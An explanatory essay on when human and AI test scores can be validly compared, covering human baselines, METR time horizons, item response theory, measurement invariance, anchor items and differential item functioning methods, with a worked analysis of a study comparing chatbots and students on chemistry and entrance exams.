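# When test scores of humans and AI systems can be validly compared

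## What it means to give people and AI systems the same test

Researchers and companies find out what AI systems can do mostly by testing them. A test consists of items, each a single question or task, and a fixed set of items for scoring AI systems is called a benchmark. Some benchmarks reuse exams written for people, while others set practical work, such as fixing a bug in a computer program. The ability a test is meant to measure is called its construct. A chemistry exam, for example, produces a count of correct answers, but its construct is knowledge of chemistry, which nobody can observe directly.

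A score of 83% is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the items were, so testers often look for a human baseline, which is the score or working time of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's results on admission tests such as the SAT and the LSAT with the distribution of human scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), who argue against this practice in *Position*, note that the reports on Llama 3 and Claude 3 had similar tables.

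Two kinds of claim now depend on such baselines. One is that a system "exceeds expert performance". For example, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the diagnostic system MAI-DxO was right on 83% of a set of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. The other is that a system "has a 50% time horizon of N hours", meaning that it has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person N hours. The research organisation METR introduced this measure, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these results put the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one work week.

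METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people. It is easy to misread as the length of time an AI system can work alone. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The words "under stated conditions" matter in both cases. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report on the Microsoft study, gives a second figure of 22% for physicians who worked without textbooks or internet search. The system leads one human baseline by 47 points and the other by 61.

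### What a total score leaves out

Each of these numbers is computed from a table that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, calls the response matrix. It has a row for each test-taker, a column for each item and, in the simplest case, a 1 or a 0 in each cell for success or failure. For MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the Stanford matrix covers 48 models and 12,257 items, and a ranking by total score reduces its nearly 590,000 cells to 48 numbers.

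An average score hides the mix of subjects behind it. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, an older benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry. Suppose a model gets 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right. It averages 84% across all these questions. A model with the opposite profile, 50% in law and 90% in chemistry, averages 56%. The first model scores higher only because there are more law questions, and nobody has shown that law is the better sign of general ability.

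The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on this index by 166 to 164, but trails by 164 to 167 on the software engineering benchmarks alone. The overall score would mislead anyone choosing a model to write software.

Two test-takers can also have the same total score but completely different patterns of scores across the items. In this invented example, the items run from easiest to hardest for people.

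| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AI system | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

We can guess from the person's row that they would probably fail a seventh, still harder item. We can't make such a guess from the AI system's row, because the system failed items that people find easy and passed items that people find hard.

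Real results partly follow this pattern. METR gives each system six attempts at each task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which means that it succeeds roughly half the time, on average, across tasks of about that length. Its success rate varied widely between individual tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

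### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that work from the cells of the table instead of the totals. They estimate test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties together from right and wrong answers. The simplest is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker an ability, a, and each item a difficulty, b, on the same scale, and relates them to the chance of a correct answer:

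P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Three values show how the formula behaves:

- If the test-taker's ability is one unit below the item's difficulty, a − b = −1, and the chance is 1 / (1 + 2.718) = 0.27.
- If the two are equal, a − b = 0, and the chance is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50.
- If ability is one unit above difficulty, a − b = 1, and the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73.

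An item's difficulty is therefore the ability level at which a test-taker has an even chance of success. (This leaves guessing aside. On a question with four options, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, and a longer formula allows for that.)

Ability a and difficulty b are commonly estimated by having a computer search for the values that make the observed 1s and 0s most probable. Only the difference a − b enters the formula, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predicted probabilities, and the analyst has to set the zero point by convention. The estimated difficulties also depend on who took the test, because an item is estimated to be hard when many able test-takers fail it, and a different group may fail different items.

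The Rasch model turns out to give a partial defence of total scores. Multiply together the chances of all the answers a test-taker gave, and the result is

exp(a × r − S) / D

where r is the number of correct answers, S is the sum of the difficulties of the items solved, and D depends on the ability and the full set of items but not on which ones the test-taker solved. Ability meets the answers only through r. Two people with the same total on the same items therefore get the same estimate of a, whichever items they solved. If the model is right, the total loses no information about ability.

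That "if" matters a great deal when an AI system takes the test. If the six items in the table have difficulties for people of −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the difficulties of the items the person solved add up to −4, and those of the items the AI system solved add up to 4. The model assigns both the same ability. But for a test-taker of any given ability, the person's pattern of answers is exp(8), or about 3,000, times as probable as the AI system's. One such unlikely pattern could be due to chance, but if AI systems kept producing patterns like it, the natural conclusion would be that the difficulties for people are wrong for AI systems. The AI systems' ability estimates would then have no clear meaning either. Psychometricians call the missing condition measurement invariance, which means that test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of each response, whichever group they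 belong to.

The Rasch model also assumes that all items separate strong from weak test-takers equally well. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each item a discrimination, k, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(a − b)))

When k = 1, this is the Rasch model. When k = 2, a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and one a unit below succeeds 12% of the time. When k = 0.5, those rates are 62% and 38%, so a single answer provides much less information about ability. Under this model, the total number of correct answers is no longer enough to estimate ability, because a correct answer on a more sharply discriminating item counts for more.

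In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) apply item response theory to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They treat a task's difficulty for AI and the time it takes a person as separate quantities, then ask how the two are related.

### Four readings of a score

People interpret a test score in at least four ways, each assuming more than the one before: as accuracy on the test's items, as ability in the domain, as competence at the job, and as a forecast of future ability.

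On the modest reading, a score measures only *accuracy on these items*. MAI-DxO gave the right diagnosis in 83% of the cases, and the physicians did so in 36%. This reading still requires correct scoring and a clear account of the conditions. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the same model gets different scores on the same items of BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, when the format of the prompt changes. When a model works through a scaffold (software that gives it tools and manages its steps), the score belongs to the combination of the two. People and AI systems don't have to find the same items hard, or arrive at their scores in the same way, for this comparison to hold.

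*Ability in the domain* extends the claim to items that were not on the test. The headline of Revell (2026), *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, extends a result on one set of cases to complex diagnoses in general. Such a claim requires items that represent the domain. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a "reasoning" benchmark that tests only the recall of facts and so does not measure reasoning. The items also should not have been in the system's training data, because a memorised answer is still correct under the first reading but is poor evidence of ability in the domain.

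If human scores are the standard of comparison, the items must also work the same way for both groups. When a candidate passes a law exam, the examiner infers that the candidate could answer other questions on law, and long experience with human candidates supports that inference. Sühr and colleagues argue that this support does not carry over to AI systems, because test designers choose, score and interpret items according to how a particular human population answers them, and an AI system does not belong to that population. They compare the practice to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. The analogy is stronger than their argument requires. We know that a robot arm has no pulse, but whether a given set of items works the same way for people and models is an open empirical question, and Sühr and colleagues themselves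 describe statistical checks for it.

*Competence at the job* also includes handling everything that separates work from test items. METR rejects this reading of its own numbers. It says an 8-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, partly because the horizon is closer to what a newcomer without background knowledge of a project could do in eight hours than to what an experienced employee could do. The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole.

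A model can score highly on tests and still not be competent at a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. This evidence covers only one employer and one kind of work.

*A forecast of future ability* rests on the same assumptions as the reading it projects forward. A prediction of when AI will do a certain job requires all of the assumptions above, plus a trend that continues and a scale that keeps its meaning as scores rise. Cotra, who works at METR, describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) how quickly such a forecast can go wrong. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less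 than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's median guess was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40. By early March METR had estimated the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

The forecast erred on the low side, so reading scores as forecasts does not always overstate AI's abilities. The size of the error is harder to establish. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers both almost no progress since Opus 4.5 and a result far above Cotra's range for the end of the year. The figure of about 40 hours that Faisal reports for November would be near the top of Cotra's range six weeks early. But METR had by then added much longer tasks to its suite, so the forecast and the result are based on partly different tasks.

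## The conditions under which two groups' scores can be compared

Psychometricians had to work out when it is valid to compare two groups' scores long before anyone tested an AI system, because they wanted to know whether tests were fair to groups such as men and women. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, states the condition, measurement invariance, in one line:

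F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x stands for a test-taker's answers, w for the ability behind them and v for the group. F is the probability distribution of the answers, and the vertical bar means "given". If we know a test-taker's ability, learning the group should not change our expectations about the answers. Under the Rasch model, this means that each item has the same difficulty for every test-taker.

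A test can be perfectly invariant even if the groups differ in ability. If AI systems know more chemistry than people, for example, they will get more chemistry items right. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of statistical methods, explains that a gap in scores therefore does not by itself show that an item is faulty.

### Three items and two winners

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 for people, and 1, 0 and −1 for AI systems. Every test-taker in both groups has an ability of 0.

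| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for people | −1 | 0 | 1 | |
| People's chance of success | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.50 |
| Difficulty for AI systems | 1 | 0 | −1 | |
| AI systems' chance of success | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.50 |

The two groups tie on the full test. Removing item 3 puts people ahead by 1.23 to 0.77, and removing item 1 instead puts AI systems ahead by the same margin. Neither group's ability changes across these comparisons, and testing more people or AI systems would only make each result more certain.

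A test designer could produce either result with good intentions. Someone who wants a demanding exam might drop item 1 because most people get it right, and AI systems would then outscore people. Someone who wants a benchmark that current systems can't solve might drop item 3, and people would then outscore AI systems.

The size of the effect depends on how many items the designer drops. In a test with 100 items of each kind, dropping one item would hardly matter, but dropping all 100 of the third kind would put people ahead by 123 to 77.

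### What each level of invariance allows

Full invariance is a lot to ask, so psychometricians distinguish weaker levels of it. They usually define these with a factor model, which treats the score on an item as a sum:

item score = intercept + loading × ability + residual

The loading is how much the expected score rises with each unit of ability, much like discrimination in item response theory. The intercept is the expected score at an ability of zero, so easier items have higher intercepts. The residual covers everything else that affects the answer, including luck. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) sets out the four usual levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

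| Level | What must be the same in both groups | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which ability | Whether the test has the same structure in both groups |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences in ability within one group against differences within the other |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The groups' average abilities |
| Strict | Also the variance of the residuals | The groups' average raw scores, even when items are marked right or wrong |

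The three-item example reaches only the metric level, because its items discriminate equally well in both groups but their difficulties differ between the groups. We could validly compare the gap between two AI systems with the gap between two people, but not an AI system's score with a person's.

Scalar invariance can fail even between similar groups of people. Meredith analysed twelve cognitive tests that 86 women and 71 men took at about age 53. The men and women still differed on a test of general information after the analysis accounted for the abilities that the tests share. Meredith thought this was almost certainly because the men had more education. If so, anyone who used that test to compare the two groups' general ability would have mistaken an effect of schooling for a difference in ability.

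The strict level matters for AI because many benchmarks mark each answer as right or wrong. On such items, random noise in the answers affects the average score as well as the spread. It pulls the chance of success towards one half, so a group with noisier answers does worse on easy items and better on hard ones. In simulations by Tse and colleagues, analyses that ignored unequal noise found group differences that did not exist, in one case 19.52% of the time. The Rasch and two-parameter models fix the amount of noise, so if one of them is right, equal discriminations and equal difficulties are enough to compare the groups' scores.

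Comparing individuals requires still more. Suppose an AI system and a person get the same score. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that we should not always infer the same ability, even if the test is invariant. Any score is partly luck, so the best estimate of a test-taker's ability lies somewhere between the score and the average of the test-taker's group. If the test is equally reliable in both groups, the two estimates differ by

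(difference between the group averages) × (1 − reliability)

Reliability here is the share of variation in scores that comes from ability. If AI systems were on average two standard deviations more able than people, and reliability were 0.8, we should expect an AI system to be 0.4 standard deviations more able than a person with the same score. This problem shrinks as tests become more reliable and is probably minor for a benchmark with thousands of items, but making a test longer doesn't remove unequal difficulties.

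### Anchor items and the identification problem

In the three-item example we chose everybody's ability, but a researcher has only the answers. Under the Rasch model, adding the same number to all of one group's abilities and item difficulties leaves every prediction unchanged. Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, conclude that the answers determine only relative difficulties, such as how much harder item 3 is than item 1 for a given group. So the answers don't determine how able one group is compared with the other.

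To get any further, the researcher needs an anchor item, meaning an item assumed to work in the same way for both groups. The choice of anchor then settles the result. Here is what happens in the example if people's ability stays at 0 and the researcher tries each item in turn:

| Anchor | Estimated ability of AI systems | Estimated difficulties for AI systems (items 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | −2 | −1, −2, −3 |
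| Item 2 | 0 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 3, 2, 1 |

In every row, the predicted success rates for AI systems on the three items are 27%, 50% and 73%. The data therefore fit equally well whether AI systems are much abler than people, or much less able but these items are easier for them. Further testing on the same items could not show which explanation is right.

The researcher can still tell that something is wrong, because item 3 is two units harder than item 1 for people and two units easier for AI systems, whichever item is the anchor. This shows that the pair of items works differently in the two groups, but not which item causes the difference.

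Real data behave in the same way. Bechger and Maris used three standard methods to look for faulty items among six that 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers had answered, comparing trainees with a vocational education and trainees who came straight from secondary school. All three methods flagged four items and cleared item 3. When Bechger and Maris removed two of the flagged items and ran the methods again, all three flagged item 3 and cleared the other two items that they had flagged before. (The next section describes such methods.)

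A common approach is to assume that most items work the same way for both groups. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items. Three work identically, and the other two are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 units. Someone who picks the item with the 0.8 difference as the anchor will overestimate the second group's ability by 0.8, and the three sound items will look too hard for that group. But if we choose the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute differences in item difficulty, the median difference sets the zero point. The true median here is zero, so we recover the correct difference in ability between the groups.

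This method works only if most items work alike for both groups. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) calls that assumption reasonable when no anchors are known, but Bechger and Maris object that the answers can neither confirm nor refute it. They add that an item in the odd minority on one test could belong to the majority on another. The assumption seems fair for two groups of students who learned from similar textbooks, but it is much bolder for people and AI systems, which learn in very different ways. An item would be a better anchor if we had some independent reason to trust it, such as knowledge of how both groups solve it, and we have little knowledge of that kind about AI systems.

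### What counts as a population of models

This section has so far treated AI systems as a group in the same sense as people. Meredith's definition begins with a parent population for which the test is suitable, an idea Meredith concedes is "slippery at best" even for humans. With AI systems, it isn't clear what the members of that population are. This matters in practice because estimating an item's difficulty for a group requires answers from many members of differing ability.

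The most natural approach is to count each model as one test-taker. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) does this with 56 language models, ten of them proprietary. The other 46 come from a nearly complete search for chat-style models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The search was careful, but it covers only what developers happened to publish, and published models are often related. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard on the same site listed about 4,500 models, many of which developers had built from a handful of originals.

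Relatives are poor substitutes for independent test-takers. If any two of n models have a correlation of r, their average is only as informative about the wider population as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent models. For 56 models and a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine models. For a correlation of 0.5, it is about two. These correlations are only illustrations, but there is some evidence that models resemble each other more than people do. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models answer survey questions as if they were human respondents, and found that their answers varied too little and were too similar from model to model. It is a separate question whether models also fail the same test items.

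Another approach is to run one model many times and count each run as a test-taker. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times, with a setting that makes its answers vary at random. GPT-4 still gave the same answer in all 100 runs on 18 of the items. Asking one person the same question 100 times would show how consistent that person is, but not how people differ, and the same is true of a model. Sühr and colleagues themselves call treating a model as a population "disputable". *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) makes better use of repeated runs by checking how consistently each model answers.

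Researchers can also produce variety by telling a model to imitate different people, but one model may still not be a good substitute for another. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared four models that imitated people using their demographic details, their memories of the COVID pandemic, or both. The number of items whose loadings differed significantly between two models ranged from 0 to 23, depending on the pair and the information provided. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were always close, while gpt-oss and DeepSeek V4 were always far apart. Imitating a survey respondent is a different task from solving a problem, so this doesn't prove that ability tests have the same defect, but it suggests that researchers should check for invariance among models before pooling them into one group to compare with people.

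Even a successful check applies only to the groups compared. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women but not when we divide each sex by age. Similarly, a test that worked equally well for people and for the chat models of 2024 might not do so for models trained differently. For now, it is sensible to read "difficulty for AI" as difficulty for a named list of systems, and to count closely related systems on that list as roughly one test-taker.

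### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They give two reasons, which call for different remedies.

They call one of them *population mismatch*, meaning that AI systems do not belong to the human population that designers used to calibrate the test. The difficulties and loadings estimated from that population may therefore be wrong for AI systems, as in the three-item example. In principle we could fix this by re-estimating the values from AI systems and finding trustworthy anchors.

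The other problem is *construct mismatch*, where the trait itself may not exist in AI systems or may take a different form. Re-estimating the values would not fix this. Psychologists derived the main dimensions of personality from differences among people, who have bodies and social lives. Anxiety, for instance, might not describe any real difference between language models. Even if the numbers for people and models happened to match, the score would lack its usual meaning.

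Similar averages don't show that two groups' scores can be compared, because they are easy to get. Sühr and colleagues report that people average between 2.89 and 3.66 on a common personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. Such questionnaires pair statements like "I am talkative" with opposites that are scored in reverse, so a program that always gave the same answer would also score near the middle. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier tests in which three models did something similar. They tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, which shifted their answers by up to 1.5 points.

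The argument is stronger for personality than for ability. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to be anxious, but fairly clear what it would mean for one to know chemistry, because we can ask it more chemistry questions and check the answers. For exams and benchmarks, population mismatch seems to be the more serious problem.

The paper's own worked example is also about personality, and it is weaker than it looks. Open-mindedness accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers to one item, but only about 6% of the variation across the 100 runs of GPT-4. If GPT-4 has a fixed degree of open-mindedness, though, its runs differ mostly by chance, and we should expect a low figure even from a perfectly good item. Sühr and colleagues do report that the questionnaire also failed when they had the model adopt different personas. (A later section takes up the factor-analytic evidence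 on ability.)

Their remedy has its own difficulty, because calibrating a test for AI requires a population of AI systems, and they list how to define that population among the open problems. They suggest that the field may need measurement methods that don't require such a population. Until those methods exist, tests made for AI would have part of the same problem as tests made for people.

### How far a claim about accuracy can go

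If MAI-DxO got more cases right than the physicians did, it still did better on those cases, whatever theory of ability is correct. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but criticize people who treat the scores as measurements of a trait.

Some researchers already present comparisons between models and people as purely descriptive. For example, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models' scores on a 50-item personality questionnaire with those of 603,322 people, and expressly does not assume invariance.

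The reply fully defends the modest reading of a score as *accuracy on these items*. In the three-item example, the groups tie on the whole test, people score higher on items 1 and 2 together, and AI systems score higher on items 2 and 3 together. These statements seem to conflict only if each is read as a claim about which group is more able.

The reply works for *ability in the domain* if we define the domain as a collection of items and draw the test from it at random. Each group's accuracy on the test is then a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole collection, whatever makes the items hard. But designers seldom draw items at random. Microsoft, for example, tested MAI-DxO on very hard cases, presumably ones that are hard for physicians. If some of those cases are easier for AI than ordinary cases are, choosing them has the same effect as dropping item 1, and the system's lead would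 be smaller across all patients than on the test.

Sühr and colleagues give another reason for caution about new items. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image recognition benchmarks, models largely kept their ranking, but their accuracy changed considerably. They add that even rankings are stable only among models with the same training data, which a comparison with people can never satisfy. If "ability" means a position on a scale that people share, as in "as able as a typical specialist", a claim about ability requires invariance and an anchor, and counting correct answers can't provide either.

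The reply gives little help with *competence at the job*. We can expect a person who passes the bar exam to have many skills that the exam never tests, such as knowing not to invent court cases. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. A system's exam score does not show that it has those skills. It is safer to give the system the job's actual tasks and judge the results, as Epoch AI did with its own work.

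*A forecast of future ability* can extend a trend in accuracy on a fixed benchmark without comparing AI with people, but it is useful only until scores approach 100%. Predicting when AI will match human experts requires a scale that covers both the experts and future systems, and the items must keep the same relative difficulties from one generation of systems to the next.

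## How to find questions that work differently for people and models

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers of equal ability have different chances of getting it right depending on their group. Total scores can't reveal DIF, because two groups can tie on a test whose items work differently for them, as we have already seen, and a gap in totals doesn't prove DIF either. For example, *Checking Equity* (Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues, 2017) reports a 20-item physiology test on which men averaged 12.70 and women 11.92, but three different methods found no item with DIF. The gap therefore seems to reflect a real difference in understanding.

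### Matching on the rest score

Ability can't be observed, so the simpler methods use a stand-in for it. To check item 7 of a 22-item test, we count each test-taker's correct answers on the other 21 items, which is called the rest score. We then compare people and AI systems with the same or nearly the same rest score. If item 7 works alike for both groups, they should answer it correctly about equally often.

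The rest score in effect uses all the other items as anchors, so the identification problem from the previous section remains. Henninger, Debelak and Strobl (2022), in *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees Based on the Mantel–Haenszel Effect*, point out that a score is a good basis for matching only if its items have no DIF or if the DIF in some items cancels out the DIF in others, and they call both assumptions unlikely. A common remedy is purification, in which the researcher runs the analysis, removes the flagged items from the matching score, and runs it again, sometimes repeating this until the list of flagged items stops changing.

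Leaving the studied item out of the score can also introduce bias. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning*, showed that if one group is abler, matching on the rest score makes items seem to favour that group even when every item works identically for both groups. This happens because, as Sočan explained for comparisons of individuals, test-takers from the abler group are on average still somewhat abler than others with the same score. Under the Rasch model, including the studied item in the score removes this bias.

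### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

Mantel and Haenszel published their procedure in 1959 for studies of disease. Holland and Thayer discussed its use on test items in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (1986). The procedure uses odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Here is an invented item, with test-takers sorted into two levels of rest score.

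| Rest score | People right | People wrong | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 12 | 8 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 36 | 4 |

At the low level, people's odds of success are 40/60 = 0.67 and the AI systems' odds are 12/8 = 1.5. At the high level they are 4 and 9. In both cases people's odds are 0.44 times those of the AI systems. The procedure combines the levels into one odds ratio:

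α = sum of (people right × AI wrong / T) ÷ sum of (people wrong × AI right / T)

T is the number of test-takers at that level, and the sums run over the levels. In the example, α = (2.67 + 2.29) / (6 + 5.14) = 0.44. A value of 1 would mean no DIF, below 1 means the item favours AI systems, and above 1 means it favours people. Without matching, the ratio would have been 0.375, which exaggerates the difference because more of the AI systems are at the high level.

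With thousands of test-takers, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American test publisher, also sorts items by the size of the effect. In round numbers, an odds ratio below 1.5 is class A (negligible), from 1.5 to 2 is class B (moderate), and 2 or more is class C (large). Ratios below 1 are inverted first, so 0.5 counts as 2. ETS actually uses the delta scale, which is −2.35 times the natural logarithm of the odds ratio α, with cut-offs at 1 and 1.5 and a significance test. The item in the example has a delta of 1.9.

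In item response theory, if the Rasch model holds within each group, the logarithm of α is the difference between the item's difficulties for the two groups. The example item is therefore 0.81 units easier for AI systems. Class C starts at roughly two-thirds of a unit, far below the two-unit difference for the unequal items in the previous section's three-item example.

### Logistic regression

In the example, AI systems have the same advantage in odds at both levels. Psychometricians call this *uniform* DIF. When the advantage changes with ability, the DIF is *non-uniform*, and a single odds ratio can miss it because an advantage at one level may cancel out a disadvantage at another.

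Logistic regression can detect both kinds. It predicts the logarithm of the odds of success on an item:

log odds = β0 + β1 × R + β2 × G + β3 × (R × G)

R is the rest score, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for an AI system. β0 sets the starting level, and β1 measures how much success on the item rises with the rest score. β2 shifts the whole curve for AI systems, and β3, the interaction term, makes it steeper or flatter than the curve for people. The item has no DIF if β2 and β3 are both zero, uniform DIF if only β2 is nonzero, and non-uniform DIF if β3 is nonzero.

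If β0 = −2, β1 = 0.2, β2 = −2 and β3 = 0.2, people with a rest score of 5 succeed 27% of the time and AI systems with the same score 12%. At a rest score of 10, both succeed half the time, and at 15, AI systems succeed 88% of the time and people 73%. Which group this item favours therefore depends on the level of ability.

The researcher first fits the model with only the rest score, then adds the group term, then the interaction, and tests whether each addition improves the fit by more than chance would. As with the odds ratio, requiring a minimum effect size excludes differences too small to matter.

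### Six chatbots take two exams

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to people and chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. To their knowledge, they were the first to use DIF analysis on chatbots' test answers. They used two tests, both of which included figures and formulas. One was a set of 22 multiple-choice chemistry items that 931 high school students had taken to prepare for their final exam. The other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, with answers from over 4,800 people.

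The researchers used an older and a newer chatbot from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. They gave each chatbot the whole test as a PDF and asked for a list of final answers. They repeated this 20 times per chatbot in separate sessions and treated each of the 120 answer lists as an artificial student. They counted skipped items as wrong, as they did for people.

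On the chemistry test, students got 71% of the items right on average and chatbots got 76%. But the Spearman correlation between the two groups' success rates on the 22 items is only about 0.05, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Knowing which items students found hard therefore tells us almost nothing about which were hard for these chatbots. The averages and the correlation are this report's own calculations from the published table.

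That figure is imprecise, because with only 22 items the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. Chatbots also scored above 90% on nine of the items, and small differences among such high scores can change the ranking. Still, the true correlation could be close to 1 only if these items were very unusual.

We can see the problem in items 7 and 16 without any matching. Among students, 97% solved item 7 and 43% solved item 16. Chatbots solved item 7 in 67% of runs and item 16 in 92%. So item 16 was harder than item 7 for students but easier for chatbots. Under a Rasch model with the same item difficulties for everyone, this reversal could happen only by chance, because any group, whatever its ability, would do better on the easier item. As in the three-item example, we can't tell from the reversal which of the two items works differently for students and chatbots.

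### What the two methods flagged

Zeinfeld and colleagues first dropped people whose rest scores were outside the chatbots' range, so that people and chatbots could be compared at each score level. For the Mantel-Haenszel analysis, they sorted test-takers into at most four levels of rest score and flagged an item if the result was significant and in class B or C. For the regression, they required a significant group or interaction term and an increase of at least 0.035 in McFadden's R², which measures how well a regression fits compared with one that ignores ability and group.

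| | Chemistry (22 items) | Entrance exam (40 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel | 17 | 29 |
| Regression | 10 | 10 |
| Regression, favouring chatbots | 4 | 6 |
| Regression, favouring people | 6 | 4 |

Half of the 20 items flagged by the regression had non-uniform DIF. These proportions are high compared with those between some groups of people. In *Differential Item Functioning Among English Language Learners on a Large-Scale Mathematics Assessment*, Liu and Bradley (2021) compared American students who spoke English at home with students who did not. Ten of the 76 items were flagged by all three of their methods, and all ten favoured the students who spoke English at home. The studies used different thresholds, so the comparison is rough.

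However, something is wrong with the published directions. The Mantel-Haenszel analysis also flagged all 20 items that the regression flagged, but the two tables give opposite directions for every one. For example, the regression table lists item 16 as favouring chatbots, while the Mantel-Haenszel table lists it as favouring people.

The success rates for items 7 and 16 match the regression table but not the Mantel-Haenszel table. Without matching on rest scores, the odds ratio for item 16 is about 0.07, a huge advantage for chatbots. Matching could hardly reverse an advantage that large when the two groups have such similar averages. For item 7, the ratio is about 15, a huge advantage for people. The most likely explanation is that the labels in the Mantel-Haenszel table are reversed, perhaps because the software treated the chatbots as the baseline group.

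Zeinfeld and colleagues interpret the disagreement differently. They cite items 6 and 7, on which students did much better, as favoring chatbots once ability is taken into account, and they call it a key observation that DIF can favor the group with the lower raw score. This is possible in principle, but these items are not evidence of it if the labels are reversed. The rest of this section relies on the regression results because they don't depend on the faulty table.

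### Placebo groups and the quality filter

To find out how often the methods raise false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people and reran both analyses. They did this 50 times for each test. Since both groups now came from the same human population, any flagged item was a false alarm.

On the entrance exam, the regression raised no false alarms in 50 runs. On the chemistry test, it flagged items 5, 9 and 10 between 8 and 11 times each. The Mantel-Haenszel method raised false alarms on many items, but no more than five times on any one. Zeinfeld and colleagues concluded that the regression is far more stable and that the Mantel-Haenszel method is unreliable without further filtering.

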